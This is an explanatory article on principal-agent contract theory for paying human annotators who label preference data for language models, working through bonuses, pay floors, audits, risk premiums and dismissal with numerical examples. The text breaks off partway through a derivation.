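# Paying for careful evaluation when effort cannot be observed: principal-agent contracts for human and AI evaluators

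## Why is careful evaluation hard to pay for?

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, for work that depends on effort the principal cannot see. The burden of that effort falls on the agent, while most of the benefit goes to the principal, so a self-interested agent will tend to put in too little. Economists call this moral hazard. The standard example is that people with full insurance cover may become more careless, as Ellingsen, Persson and Persson (2016) explain in *Popular information*, a background note on that year's Nobel prize in economics.

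Anyone who buys a judgement has this problem. A journal editor cannot see whether a referee read the proofs, and a firm that commissions an audit cannot see whether the auditor examined the evidence. In such cases the agent is an evaluator, and the hidden effort is the care that makes a judgement more likely to be right.

A company that trains a language model may buy preference labels from annotators, who see a prompt and two candidate answers and mark the better one. The company can use a large set of these labels to train a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then tune the language model towards high scores, or it can tune the language model on the labelled pairs directly. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models carelessness simply: on each item, the annotator either reads both answers and reports a real preference, or flips a coin. The company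 wants nearly all items to be read properly, but it cannot observe what share were, because a coin flip produces the same kind of label as a real preference.

Evaluators can produce poor labels without bad intentions. Liu and colleagues mention exhaustion and lack of expertise as ordinary causes, and they cite earlier work that found noise in more than 20% of the labels in many preference datasets. That figure alone doesn't show how much of the noise comes from carelessness and how much from honest differences of taste.

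### Paying by the hour and paying by the item

Much of this work pays by the hour. The Swedish business site Dagens PS, in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, reports an average of 31 dollars an hour for AI trainers overall and 111 dollars for the specialists whom the broker Mercor places with AI laboratories. A high rate may well attract better people, but once hired, they earn the same for an hour of clicking as for an hour of reading. Well-paid annotators have more to lose from being dismissed, which could keep them careful, but only if somebody sometimes catches the careless ones. In that case, the company already has some evidence about care and could have tied pay to it.

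Paying by the item is worse. Suppose an item earns 50 cents, a proper reading takes three minutes and a random guess takes ten seconds. A careful annotator then makes 10 dollars an hour, and one who guesses makes 180. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the general argument. When quantity is easy to measure, quality is hard to measure, and both compete for the same hours, paying more for quantity increases the earnings an agent gives up by spending time on quality. If the principal cannot measure quality at all, her best option is to put no incentive on quantity either. So there is a decent case for hourly pay. It doesn't reward care, but because it doesn't reward rushing either, the annotator's own conscience or interest in the job can still influence the work.

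Actual contracts often combine features of hourly wages and piece rates. A contractor who graded AI output told Bianet, for *Humans in the machine*, that the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. Such terms make an hourly wage much like a piece rate. Earlier, contract workers who rated answers from Google's chatbot Bard told Fortune (2023) that an automated system flagged them for taking too long; Google disputed the description.

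*The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into...*, an article by Landymore for the news site Futurism, relays an Inc. magazine report about Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. According to the report, which was based on internal documents, "spammers" flooded a project for Google with gibberish and machine-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them were still paid. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before customers received anything. These accounts come from workers and leaked documents, and the companies dispute several of them, but they fit what the pay rules would lead one to expect.

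### Why not just look at the output?

A factory owner can measure bolts and pay only for the good ones, but a company that buys preference labels often has nothing to measure them against. People legitimately differ over which of two answers is better, so a label that an inspector disagrees with may not be a mistake. If 55 out of 100 attentive readers would prefer the first answer, a careful annotator picks it with probability 0.55 and one who flips a coin picks it with probability 0.5, so the company can learn almost nothing from a single label about which of them it hired. In three of the four preference datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, most comparisons were vague in this way.

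The company learns something about the quality of its data when it trains a model on them, and some earlier proposals tied annotators' pay to the trained model's accuracy. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, consider this infeasible for language models. The result arrives long after the annotator has finished, and it consists of dozens of different test scores. Above all, the company trains on a mixture of labels from many annotators, often together with data generated by other AI systems, so it cannot tell who, if anyone, is to blame for a disappointing score.

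One could try to push through all this with a large enough bonus, and it helps to see how large. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, give the formula for a team whose joint project either succeeds or fails. To make effort worthwhile for one member, the payment on success must be at least

> (that member's cost of effort) ÷ (the amount by which that member's effort raises the chance of success).

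Suppose careful work on a batch costs an annotator $2 worth of effort and raises the chance that the finished model meets its target by one in ten thousand. A bonus paid only if the model meets its target must then be at least $20,000 to make the effort worthwhile. With a thousand such annotators, the company must promise $20 million in bonuses. If the model has a 50% chance of meeting its target, the company spends $10 million on average to obtain $2,000 worth of care. With a smaller bonus, each annotator would do better to skip the effort and rely on the work of the other 999.

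So the company needs evidence about individual annotators. According to Liu, Cai and colleagues, current practice relies on "an honor code" or on cumbersome checks by experts. Better checks exist, but they all yield imperfect evidence, and contract theory studies how to use such evidence.

### The model

A contract, in this theory, is a rule announced in advance that ties pay to things the principal can observe. Events run in a fixed order:

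1. The principal offers a contract and is bound by it.
2. The evaluator accepts or refuses. Refusing brings the outside option, which is whatever the evaluator would get from other work or from leisure.
3. An evaluator who has accepted chooses how much care to take. The principal does not see this choice.
4. The principal sees a signal, for example whether a label matched an answer key. Care makes a good signal more likely but does not guarantee it.
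5. The principal pays what the contract prescribes for that signal.

The evaluator decides whether to take care after reading the contract, so a principal who knows what care costs the evaluator and how the signal behaves can predict that decision. She can therefore be quite sure that the evaluator took care even though effort is hidden, but she can make the payment depend only on the signal.

The evaluator's pay, *w*, is uncertain because it depends on an uncertain signal. Pay of *w* gives the evaluator utility *u*(*w*). Careful work reduces the evaluator's utility by *c*, while careless work does not reduce it. The evaluator's outside option has utility *U*. E[ · | careful] is the average over possible signals when the evaluator takes care. A contract must satisfy two conditions to get careful work.

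The incentive compatibility constraint requires that careful work leave the evaluator at least as well off as careless work:

> E[*u*(*w*) | careful] − *c* ≥ E[*u*(*w*) | careless]

The participation constraint requires that accepting the contract and working carefully leave the evaluator at least as well off as refusing:

> E[*u*(*w*) | careful] − *c* ≥ *U*

Flat pay gives the evaluator no financial incentive to take care. If the evaluator receives the same *w* whatever the signal, incentive compatibility becomes *u*(*w*) − *c* ≥ *u*(*w*), which is false for every *w* as long as care takes effort (*c* > 0). Raising the wage adds the same amount to both sides, so a generous flat wage easily satisfies the participation constraint but does nothing to satisfy incentive compatibility.

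If the principal could observe care, she could write it into the contract and would need only the participation constraint. She would pay a fixed sum that covers the cost of care and the evaluator's outside option, on condition that the evaluator was careful. Economists call the best result she can reach this way the first-best. The second-best is the best she can reach when effort is hidden and both constraints apply. It can never be better for her than the first-best, and the gap between them is what she loses because she cannot observe effort.

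Hidden effort may also cost the principal nothing. Holmström lists the cases where this happens. In one, the agent cares only about average pay, so the principal can let the agent keep everything the work produces in return for a fixed fee. The agent then bears the full gain or loss from their effort and so chooses the right amount of it. The principal can set the fee so that the agent does exactly as well as they would by turning the contract down. Hidden effort costs the principal something only when the contract faces a further obstacle, and the literature has concentrated on two.

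One reason is a pay floor, also known as limited liability, which means that pay cannot fall below some level, usually zero. An annotator who earns a few dollars a batch will not pay a fee up front or accept fines for wrong labels. *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) attributes the model with this restriction to Sappington (1983). A principal who cannot punish failure has to reward success instead, so the evaluator may earn a rent, meaning pay beyond the cost of effort and the outside option.

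The other obstacle is risk aversion. A risk-averse person prefers a certain 5 dollars to a coin toss for 10 dollars or nothing, because their utility *u* rises more and more slowly as pay *w* grows. When pay depends on an imperfect signal, even a careful evaluator sometimes fails the check through bad luck, so a risk-averse evaluator will want extra pay for bearing that risk.

The answer depends on which obstacle an author assumes. Dütting and colleagues assume a pay floor and risk-neutral agents. Both annotator papers from 2025 assume risk aversion and upper and lower limits on pay, and Liu and colleagues call the case without risk aversion trivial. That case is trivial only if the evaluator can be made to pay when the outcome is bad. For someone doing piecework on a website, the pay floor is probably a more realistic obstacle than risk aversion, though both can apply at once.

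### Where the model came from

Economists developed this model over about a dozen years. Spence and Zeckhauser (1971), in *Insurance, Information, and Individual Action*, studied insurance contracts under different assumptions about what the insurer can observe. Stephen Ross's 1973 paper on the economic theory of agency was mainly about how to share risk so that both sides want the same gambles. According to Holmström, James Mirrlees gave the first general analysis of how to motivate an agent to work diligently, in a paper that circulated from 1975 but was not published until 1999.

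In 1979, Milton Harris and Artur Raviv examined how the best contract depends on the available means of monitoring. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, derived the exact condition under which an additional, imperfect piece of information allows a better contract, and Steven Shavell reached the same result independently. Economists had been solving these problems by checking only that the agent could not gain from a slightly different level of effort, a shortcut that Mirrlees had shown is not generally valid. Grossman and Hart (1983), in *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem*, replaced it with a procedure for finding the cheapest way to bring about any given action. The principal can then compare the actions and choose the one that suits her best.

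Computer scientists began applying the model to online piecework in the 2010s and to people who label data for language models in about 2025, with the two papers already described. A 2024 paper by Hao and Duan studied strategic annotators, but those annotators misreport to pull the language model towards their own views, not to save effort. In 2026 *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* extended the approach to people who review an AI system's output. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes human feedback in general as "elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed."

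### A running example

A very small example illustrates most of the theory. An evaluator labels a batch of items, either carefully or carelessly. The principal audits an item by comparing the evaluator's label with an answer key.

| | Cost to the evaluator | Chance that an audited item matches the key |
|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 2 dollars | 0.9 |
| Careless work | 0 dollars | 0.5 |

The 0.5 is the chance of matching the key by guessing between two options. The 0.9 is below 1 because attentive people sometimes misread an item or disagree with the key, so neither a match nor a mismatch proves whether the evaluator was careful. Both figures fit the formula that Liu and colleagues use for such checks, with *k* set to 0.8. In that formula, the chance of a match is (1 + *kη*)/2, where *η* is the share of items the annotator reads properly and *k* measures how informative the check is. Their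 annotators can choose any *η* between zero and one, whereas the evaluator in the table must choose either zero or one.

The example assumes that the principal has an answer key for at least some items. For preference labels, that means finding comparisons on which attentive people mostly agree. A contract for one audited item then sets two payments, one for an answer that matches the key and one for an answer that doesn't. A flat payment of 2 dollars would cover the cost of care for an evaluator with no better option, but that evaluator would take the money and flip the coin instead. The required gap between the two payments and the principal's average payment both depend on which constraint binds, meaning which one would lower her bill if it were relaxed.

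## Which constraint sets the price: acceptance or care?

The gap between the two payments is the easier half of the problem, because the smallest gap that motivates care does not depend on the evaluator's alternatives. A careful evaluator passes the check with probability *pH*, a careless one passes with probability *pL*, and care costs the evaluator *c*. In the running example, these are 0.9, 0.5 and 2 dollars. The contract can be split into a base, which the evaluator always gets, and a bonus, which they get only if the audited item matches the key. The evaluator in this section is risk-neutral, so only average pay matters to them.

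Careful work then brings base + *pH* × bonus − *c* on average, and careless work brings base + *pL* × bonus. The base appears on both sides and drops out. Care is at least as good as guessing when

> bonus ≥ *c* ÷ (*pH* − *pL*)

In the example, the minimum bonus is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 dollars. A bonus of 4 dollars would fail because care would raise average pay by only 1.60 dollars, less than the 2-dollar cost of effort. At exactly 5 dollars the evaluator is indifferent, and the theory assumes they then take care; an extra cent would make care the better choice. Dütting and colleagues' formula for a member of a team has the same form, but one person's care affects an audit of their own labels far more than it affects a joint project.

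The choice of audited item matters just as much. If the principal audits a vague comparison, on which attentive readers split 55 to 45, care raises the chance of a match by only 0.05, so the smallest bonus that will induce the same 2 dollars of effort is 40 dollars.

A careful evaluator earns the 5-dollar bonus nine times in ten, so average pay is the base plus 4.50 dollars. The lowest base the principal can set depends on whether she can fine the evaluator and on what the evaluator could be doing instead.

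### If the principal can impose fines

If the evaluator's outside option is worth nothing, the principal can set the base at minus 2.50 dollars, so that the evaluator receives 2.50 for a match and pays 2.50 for a mismatch. A careful evaluator earns 0.9 × 2.50 − 0.1 × 2.50 = 2 dollars on average, which exactly covers the effort. Guessing earns nothing on average, so the evaluator has no reason to prefer it. The principal pays 2 dollars on average, the same as if she could watch the evaluator work. If the outside option is worth *U* dollars, she raises both payments by *U* and pays 2 + *U* on average.

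In *The Theory of Incentives I*, a textbook draft, Laffont and Martimort (2001) solve the general form of this two-effort model and conclude that moral hazard is "not an issue" for a risk-neutral agent. They also point out that many other contracts do equally well. With a bonus of 20 dollars and a base of minus 16, on average the careful evaluator still receives 2 dollars and a guesser loses 6. The principal can therefore make the incentive as strong as she likes without paying more on average than it takes to get the evaluator to accept the contract.

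Harris and Raviv (1979) proved an older, more general version of this result in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*. They showed that if the agent is risk-neutral, the principal gains nothing from observing the agent's effort. Any contract, including one that depends directly on effort, leaves the principal with some average amount. She could instead offer a contract under which the agent hands over exactly that amount, whatever happens, and keeps the rest of what the work produces. The principal is no worse off, since she gets the same average without the uncertainty. The agent is no worse off either, because they could choose the same effort as before and earn the same average, and they may do better by choosing differently.

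This is the fixed-fee arrangement that Holmström describes. It needs a payoff that both sides can observe, and a buyer of labels has no such payoff for any one annotator. The $2.50 fine avoids this problem because it depends only on the audit. But both contracts require the evaluator to accept losses.

The result also holds for richer kinds of judgement. In *Buying Opinions*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2022) study an adviser who chooses what to learn about and how much, then reports an opinion that nobody can verify directly. The principal can base payment on the report and the truth, which comes out later. If the adviser is risk-neutral and the principal can impose negative payments, the principal can buy practically any amount of learning for its cost plus the adviser's outside option. In the model in *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (2022), allowing negative payments reduces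 the agent's surplus to zero but doesn't change which actions the principal can induce.

Annotators have good reason to refuse fines. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, discuss a similar penalty, the performance bond, which a worker deposits in advance and forfeits if caught shirking. Workers may not have the money. A more fundamental problem is that the firm can keep the bond by claiming that a worker shirked, and outsiders can't easily check the claim. An annotation company that wrote the answer key and graded the audits would have the same incentive to make false claims.

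### If pay cannot fall below zero

If pay cannot fall below zero, the lowest possible base is zero. The evaluator then gets 5 dollars for a match and nothing for a mismatch. A careful evaluator earns 4.50 on average, which leaves a surplus of 2.50 after the 2 dollar cost of effort.

That surplus equals what a guesser would earn. Someone who flips a coin on every item passes half the time and collects 2.50 dollars on average for no effort. The principal cannot take this money away without fines, so careful work has to pay the evaluator at least as much after the cost of effort. The surplus is *pL* × *c* ÷ (*pH* − *pL*), and it disappears only if guessers never pass.

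A partial fine also lowers what the principal pays. If the evaluator could lose at most 1 dollar, the payments would be 4 dollars for a match and minus 1 dollar for a mismatch, averaging 3.50 dollars. Laffont and Martimort show that each extra dollar of possible loss saves the principal a dollar until the evaluator's surplus is gone, which happens here at a maximum loss of 2.50 dollars.

If the outside option is worth nothing, the evaluator earns a rent of 2.50 dollars. If it is worth 1 dollar, the principal still pays 4.50 on average and the rent shrinks to 1.50. The principal does not have to raise pay, because the pay needed for care was already more than enough to get the evaluator to accept. She has to pay more only when the outside option exceeds 2.50. If it is worth 4 dollars, for instance, she can offer a base of 1.50 and a bonus of 5, for an average of 6 dollars, which equals the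 cost of care plus the outside option.

The average bill under a floor of zero is therefore the larger of two numbers:

> *c* + *U*  or  *pH* × *c* ÷ (*pH* − *pL*)

In the example, the two constraints require the same expected pay at *U* = 2.50. Below that, the care constraint sets the price, and the pay needed to induce care is more than enough for the evaluator to accept the contract. Above it, the acceptance constraint sets the price, and inducing care adds nothing to the expected cost as long as the contract keeps the 5-dollar gap. A flat payment of 6 dollars costs the same on average as the contract with a base of 1.50, but it gives the evaluator no incentive to do more than guess.

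Specialists with good alternatives, such as those whom Mercor places at 111 dollars an hour, are probably above the switch point. A principal could motivate them to take care at no extra cost by moving part of their existing pay into a bonus, at least if they don't mind the uncertainty. People with poor alternatives cost more to motivate, relative to what they would accept.

Whitmeyer and Zhang find the same kind of switch when a principal buys an opinion from an adviser. If payments cannot fall below zero and the adviser's outside option is low, the principal pays more than the first-best cost. When there are only two possible truths, they show that this extra cost vanishes exactly when the amount of learning she asks for is small enough relative to the adviser's cost of learning and outside option.

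The switch point moves with the floor. Gottlieb and Moreira (2021), in *Simple Contracts with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, give minimum-wage laws as an example of a real-world floor. If the law required at least 1 dollar a batch, the cheapest contract that produces care would pay 1 dollar for a mismatch and 6 for a match, and the switch point would be 3.50. The switch disappears if the evaluator can see the result, walk away and still collect the outside option. No payment can then be lower than the outside option, so the floor rises with it and the evaluator always keeps the full 2.50. Being able to walk away like this seems unlikely in piecework, since an evaluator who has spent an hour on one batch can't sell that hour again.

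### What "binds more" means

A constraint can hold with equality without adding to the principal's average bill. With fines of 2.50 dollars, for example, both constraints hold with equality, yet the need to make care worthwhile adds nothing to the bill. A constraint's shadow price is a better measure of its cost. It is the amount by which the average bill would fall if the principal could violate the constraint by one dollar or, for larger changes, the rate at which the bill would start to fall.

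Relaxing the participation constraint by a dollar means the evaluator's outside option gets a dollar worse. Relaxing incentive compatibility by a dollar means the evaluator will take care even if it leaves them a dollar worse off than guessing, perhaps out of conscience. With a pay floor and no outside option, the bonus then has to compensate the evaluator for only 1 dollar of effort instead of 2. It falls from 5 dollars to 2.50, and average pay falls from 4.50 to 2.25, a saving of 2.25.

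| | Fines allowed | Floor at zero, outside option below 2.50 | Floor at zero, outside option above 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay | 2 + *U* | 4.50 | 2 + *U* |
| Rent | 0 | 2.50 − *U* | 0 |
| Shadow price of participation | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shadow price of incentive compatibility | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |
| Shadow price of the pay floor | no floor | 1 | 0 |

Participation "binds more" if relaxing the participation constraint by a dollar would save the principal more than relaxing the incentive compatibility constraint by a dollar. With a risk-neutral evaluator, one of these two savings is zero except exactly at the switch point, where the evaluator's surplus over effort equals the outside option. With a risk-averse evaluator, both can be positive at once.

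A principal can also use these prices to decide which improvements to spend money on. Suppose better instructions or a clearer interface cut the effort cost of a careful batch from 2 dollars to 1. A principal who can impose fines saves 1 dollar a batch. One who faces a pay floor and an evaluator with no alternatives saves 2.25 dollars, because she can also shrink the bonus that guessers would have collected. Recruiting where people have even worse alternatives saves this second principal nothing.

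The 2.25 depends on the quality of the check, and a better check would lower it.

### Better checks shrink the rent

Divide the top and bottom of the pay formula by *pH*, and average pay under the floor becomes

> *c* ÷ (1 − *pL*/*pH*)

So the bill depends on the two pass rates only through the likelihood ratio *pH*/*pL*, which measures how much more likely careful work is to pass than careless work. In the example, the ratio is 1.8.

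This can favour tests that look harsh, because a test costs more when guessers often pass it. Suppose careful evaluators always pass one test and guessers pass it half the time. Average pay is then 4 dollars. Suppose careful evaluators pass another test only half the time, but guessers pass it one time in twenty. The bonus is then 4.44 dollars, but average pay is only 2.22 dollars because careful evaluators often miss the bonus.

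The principal can build a harsh test from ordinary audits by checking several items from the same batch and paying the bonus only if all of them match. The evaluator's effort still costs 2 dollars, since it covers the whole batch.

| Audited items, all of which must match | Careful evaluator passes | Careless evaluator passes | Least bonus | Average pay | Surplus over effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
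| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 3.58 | 2.11 | 0.11 |

Two audits remove almost two thirds of the surplus and five remove nearly all of it. The last column also gives the switch point, so with five audits, acceptance sets the price for any evaluator whose outside option is worth more than 11 cents.

The principal should pay only for a perfect score. Laffont and Martimort explain that when several results are possible and pay has a floor, a risk-neutral agent should be paid only for the result with the highest likelihood ratio. With two audits, a careful evaluator is 3.24 times as likely as a guesser to get both right, but only 0.36 times as likely to get exactly one right, so money paid for exactly one match would go mostly to guessers. Paying 2.50 for each match would also induce care, but the principal's average bill would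 be 4.50, the same as with a single audit.

Under the five-audit contract, an evaluator does worse by reading only some of the items than by reading all or none of them, at least if effort rises in proportion to the number of items read. Someone who reads half of them passes about 17% of the time, earns 60 cents on average and spends a dollar's worth of effort, for a net loss of 40 cents. Reading everything or nothing leaves a net gain of 11 cents.

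By the same arithmetic, twenty audits would bring the expected payment within a hundredth of a cent of the 2-dollar minimum. An evaluator who worked carefully every time would receive about 16.45 dollars roughly one time in eight and nothing otherwise. A risk-neutral evaluator would accept that contract, but most people would presumably want extra pay for the risk. The audits also cost money, so choosing how many to run is a separate problem.

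### Is the risk-neutral case trivial?

Liu and colleagues call the risk-neutral case trivial because a single evaluation sample is then enough, citing Harris and Raviv. The running example is an easy test of this claim.

It is right when the contract allows fines, but wrong when pay can't fall below zero and there is no outside option. With fines, one audit brings the bill down to 2 dollars, and no further audit could lower it. In the second case, one audit leaves the bill at 4.50 dollars, and four more would save 2.39 dollars a batch. Harris and Raviv's theorem doesn't cover the second case, because their contract lets the agent lose money whenever the work turns out badly.

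Whether the risk-neutral case is trivial therefore depends on how low pay can go, which Liu and colleagues leave open. For it to be trivial in the example, the lowest allowed pay must be at least 2.50 dollars below the outside option. With the vague comparison as the only check, it must be 20 dollars below, for a task that takes 2 dollars of effort. The remark is therefore least likely to hold for preference labels, where weak checks are common and few annotators would risk 20 dollars.

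In *Limited liability contracts between principal and agent*, Sappington (1983) showed how Harris and Raviv's result changes when the agent's losses are limited. The working-paper version, *Limited Liability Contracts*, objects that the result relies on institutions that hold the agent to the contract even if it ruins him, whereas bankruptcy law, for example, does the opposite. Sappington's agent is risk-neutral, signs the contract, learns how productive the work will be, and then chooses how much to do. With a limit on losses, the principal deliberately gives up some efficient work. In a numerical example with equally likely good and bad states, the efficient output in the bad state is 1/2, but the principal asks for only 2/7. Asking for more would let an agent in the good state earn more by doing only the bad-state amount, so the principal would have to pay more in the good state too.

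Care in the running example is all or nothing, so the principal must either buy all of it or go without. Suppose a careful batch is worth 3 dollars more to her than a careless one, and the evaluator has no outside option. Care costs 2 dollars, so it is worth having, but under the floor she would have to pay 4.50 dollars for it, so she doesn't buy it. Laffont and Martimort describe the range in which this happens, here when care is worth between 2 and 4.50 dollars, as the one where hidden effort and limited liability together prevent worthwhile work. The waste comes from losing the careful evaluation, since the rent by itself only transfers money from the principal to the evaluator.

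*Limited liability and incentive contracting with ex-ante action choices* (Innes, 1990) covers an agent who has to act before knowing how things will turn out, which is closer to an annotator's position. As Gottlieb and Moreira summarise the result, the best contract is a debt contract, provided that higher output is better evidence of effort and the principal never loses from higher output. The principal collects everything up to a fixed amount and the agent keeps the rest. If the only results are pass and fail, this reduces to a bonus for passing.

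All this assumes that the principal knows the evaluator's *c*, *pH* and *pL*. But some annotators read faster than others, and she may not know which. Gottlieb and Moreira prove that offering everybody the same bonus still does at least as well as letting them choose from a menu of contracts, provided there are two possible results, pay can't be negative and agents are risk-neutral. From a menu, people pick the contract that pays them most for the effort they intend to make, which is also the one that costs the principal most. Keeping only the contract with the largest bonus saves her that money and strengthens the incentive. Nobody drops out, because pay can't be negative and people can accept the contract without making any effort.

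A single bonus still overpays somebody. If careful reading takes 2 dollars' worth of effort for slow readers and 1 dollar's worth for quick ones, the 5-dollar bonus that makes slow readers careful leaves quick ones a surplus of 3.50. As long as both groups pass at the same rate, fines would not entirely remove the difference between their surpluses. *Anonymous Contracts* (2026) finds something similar for a large group of agents under one contract. Without a floor, the principal can capture the whole surplus when every agent has a different chance of success, and the hard cases are those with identical chances. With a floor, the hardest cases are instead those where the chances are spread very widely.

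### When removal is the only penalty

Many evaluators get a flat rate, and the only sanction they face is losing future work from the client. Liu and colleagues quote a worker on the annotation platform Outlier who described cheaters complaining that "they got kicked off and didn't get paid." Harris and Raviv regard dismissal as a natural form for the optimal contract when monitoring is imperfect. Under such a contract, the agent is paid on an agreed schedule if the work looks acceptable and otherwise gets a fixed, worse outcome.

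Losing a job is a penalty only if the job was better than the alternative. Shapiro and Stiglitz built their theory of unemployment on this point. In their model a worker either works or shirks, and the firm catches a shirker with probability *q* per unit of time and fires them. Jobs also end for unrelated reasons at rate *b*, and workers discount the future at interest rate *r*. With *e* for the cost of effort, a worker chooses not to shirk if the wage is at least

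> value of being unemployed, per unit of time + *e* + (*r* + *b*) × *e* ÷ *q*

The first two terms would be enough to make the worker accept the job. The third is a premium that makes the job worth keeping. It grows when shirkers are harder to catch, when workers are impatient, and when the job is likely to end soon anyway. Economists call a wage with this premium an efficiency wage, and Laffont and Martimort use the same term for the bonus in the two-effort model.

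Shapiro and Stiglitz's firm never fires a diligent worker by mistake, but the platform in the running example can remove a careful evaluator. Suppose the platform pays a flat fee per batch, audits one item in each batch, and removes the evaluator after any mismatch. A careful evaluator loses the account with probability 0.1 after each batch, and a careless one with probability 0.5. Care lowers the risk by 0.4 and costs 2 dollars, so the evaluator will take care only if keeping the account is worth at least 5 dollars. This is the least-bonus formula with future earnings in place of the bonus.

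The required fee depends on how long the work will last. If the project goes on indefinitely and the evaluator is patient, the fee has to exceed the sum of the outside option and the cost of care by only 50 cents. A careful evaluator expects to complete ten batches before an unlucky mismatch, so the extra 50 cents per batch adds up to 5 dollars. If instead there is an even chance after every batch that the project closes, the fee must exceed that sum by 5.50 dollars. Removal is therefore a cheap incentive only when the project is likely to last. For an evaluator with no outside option, removal costs the principal more than the plain 5-dollar bonus once the chance of closure after each batch is above about 29%.

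When removal is the penalty, the principal has to match every improvement in the evaluator's alternatives in full, whereas with a bonus and a floor she could ignore improvements up to 2.50 dollars. The evaluator would still accept the old fee, but now has less to lose from removal. If a removed evaluator can open a new account the same afternoon, or move to a rival platform on the same terms, no fee will induce care. Similarly, in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, the wage needed to prevent shirking rises without limit as unemployment approaches zero. They add that search costs, skills that are useful only in one job, and a damaged reputation can also deter shirking, partly replacing unemployment. For an annotator, a rating built up over months or a qualification test that takes a day to repeat may have the same effect.

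The principal can also combine the two penalties, as the Outlier remark suggests. If a mismatch costs the evaluator 3 dollars of pay for the current batch, then keeping the account needs to be worth only another 2 dollars. Promising higher rates to evaluators who stay also gives them something to lose. Shapiro and Stiglitz observe that this is in effect a bond, because the worker accepts less at first in return for more later, and that the firm is tempted to dismiss people just before the higher rates begin. New workers also have little deferred pay at stake. Akerlof and Katz find that, where workers cannot post explicit bonds, paying a premium is cheaper than tolerating early shirking in a variety of stylised cases.

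A platform that can withhold an evaluator's last payment has a reason to accuse good evaluators falsely, because it keeps the money. If it can only remove them, it gains nothing from a false accusation, since it has to find a replacement and pay the same fee. Evaluators who suspect the platform of making false accusations to keep their pay will expect to fail some audits however carefully they work. This lowers *pH* as they see it and raises the bonus needed to make care worthwhile.

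## What does care cost when the evaluator dislikes uncertain pay?

The contract with twenty audits pays $16.45 about one time in eight and nothing otherwise. This is enough only for an evaluator who cares solely about average pay. One who dislikes uncertain pay needs compensation for the uncertainty as well as the effort. Economists call this extra pay the risk premium.

Holmström's 1979 paper treats the choice of contract as a constrained optimisation problem in which the agent can choose any level of effort. A version with two effort levels is enough to show most of the important results. Write *s*(*x*) for the evaluator's pay when the check gives result *x*. A principal who wants careful work chooses the pay rule that minimises expected pay, E[*s*(*x*) | careful], subject to the same incentive compatibility and participation constraints as before, with *s*(*x*) in place of *w*. The paper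 also allows the principal to be risk-averse, but here she cares only about her average bill, because good and bad luck tend to even out for a company that buys thousands of batches.

### An example with square-root utility

Suppose pay of *w* dollars gives the evaluator utility √*w*, careful work reduces utility by 1 unit, and the outside option is worth 3 units, the same as 9 dollars of pay. The check is still the one from the running example, with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.5.

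If the principal could see effort, she would pay a flat 16 dollars for careful work. That gives the evaluator 4 units of utility, enough to cover the effort and the outside option.

When effort is hidden, it is easiest to follow Grossman and Hart and solve for utilities first and dollars afterwards. Care raises the chance of passing by 0.4, so the evaluator must get at least 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 more units of utility from a pass than from a fail. A careful evaluator must also average 4 units. Together these conditions give 4.25 units on a pass and 1.75 on a fail. Squaring them gives payments of 18.0625 and 3.0625 dollars, and an average bill of

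> 0.9 × 18.0625 + 0.1 × 3.0625 = 16.5625 dollars

The risk premium is therefore 0.5625 dollars, but it doesn't make the evaluator better off. Their utility after subtracting the disutility of effort is still 3 units, the same as if they had refused the contract. Unlike a rent, the premium only compensates them for the risk the contract creates.

With square-root utility, average pay equals the square of average utility plus the variance of utility, so the premium has a simple formula:

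> risk premium = *c*² × *pH*(1 − *pH*) ÷ (*pH* − *pL*)²

A weaker test makes the denominator smaller. Suppose careless evaluators can match the key 65% of the time, perhaps by always picking the longer answer, which is usually the better one. The gap in utility must then be 4 units, and the premium rises to $1.44.

| Careful / careless chance of passing | Pay on a pass | Pay on a fail | Average pay | Risk premium |
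|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.5 | 18.06 | 3.06 | 16.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.9 / 0.65 | 19.36 | 0.16 | 17.44 | 1.44 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 | 36.00 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 4.00 |

In the last row, risk aversion reverses a result about harsh tests. For a risk-neutral evaluator with a pay floor and no outside option, a test that careful people pass half the time and careless people pass a quarter of the time is slightly better than the original test. For a risk-averse evaluator, it requires about seven times the risk premium, because even careful work is equally likely to earn 36 dollars or 4 dollars.

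### The condition for the cheapest contract

With more than two possible results, the principal needs a general rule for how much to pay after each. Whatever the utility function, the cheapest contract satisfies

> 1/*u*′(*s*(*x*)) = λ + μ[1 − *fL*(*x*)/*fH*(*x*)]

at every result *x*, as long as pay has room to move up and down. Here *fH*(*x*) is the probability of result *x* under careful work and *fL*(*x*) is its probability under careless work.

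To see where the condition comes from, suppose the principal promises the evaluator slightly more utility if the result is *x*. An extra dollar gives the evaluator *u*′ units of utility, so each extra unit costs the principal 1/*u*′ dollars. If utility is √*w* and the evaluator receives 16 dollars, an extra dollar adds about an eighth of a unit, so a unit costs about 8 dollars. The principal pays this only when the result is *x*, which happens with probability *fH*(*x*) if the evaluator works carefully.

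The promise also makes the job more attractive, by *fH*(*x*) per unit promised, and each unit of slack in the participation constraint saves her λ dollars. It changes the advantage of care over carelessness by *fH*(*x*) − *fL*(*x*) per unit promised, and each unit of slack in incentive compatibility saves her μ dollars. If the cost exceeds the total savings at some result, she should promise less there, and if it falls short, she should promise more. Setting the cost equal to the total savings and dividing by *fH*(*x*) gives the condition.

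In the example, 1/*u*′ is 2√*w*, so the condition becomes two equations:

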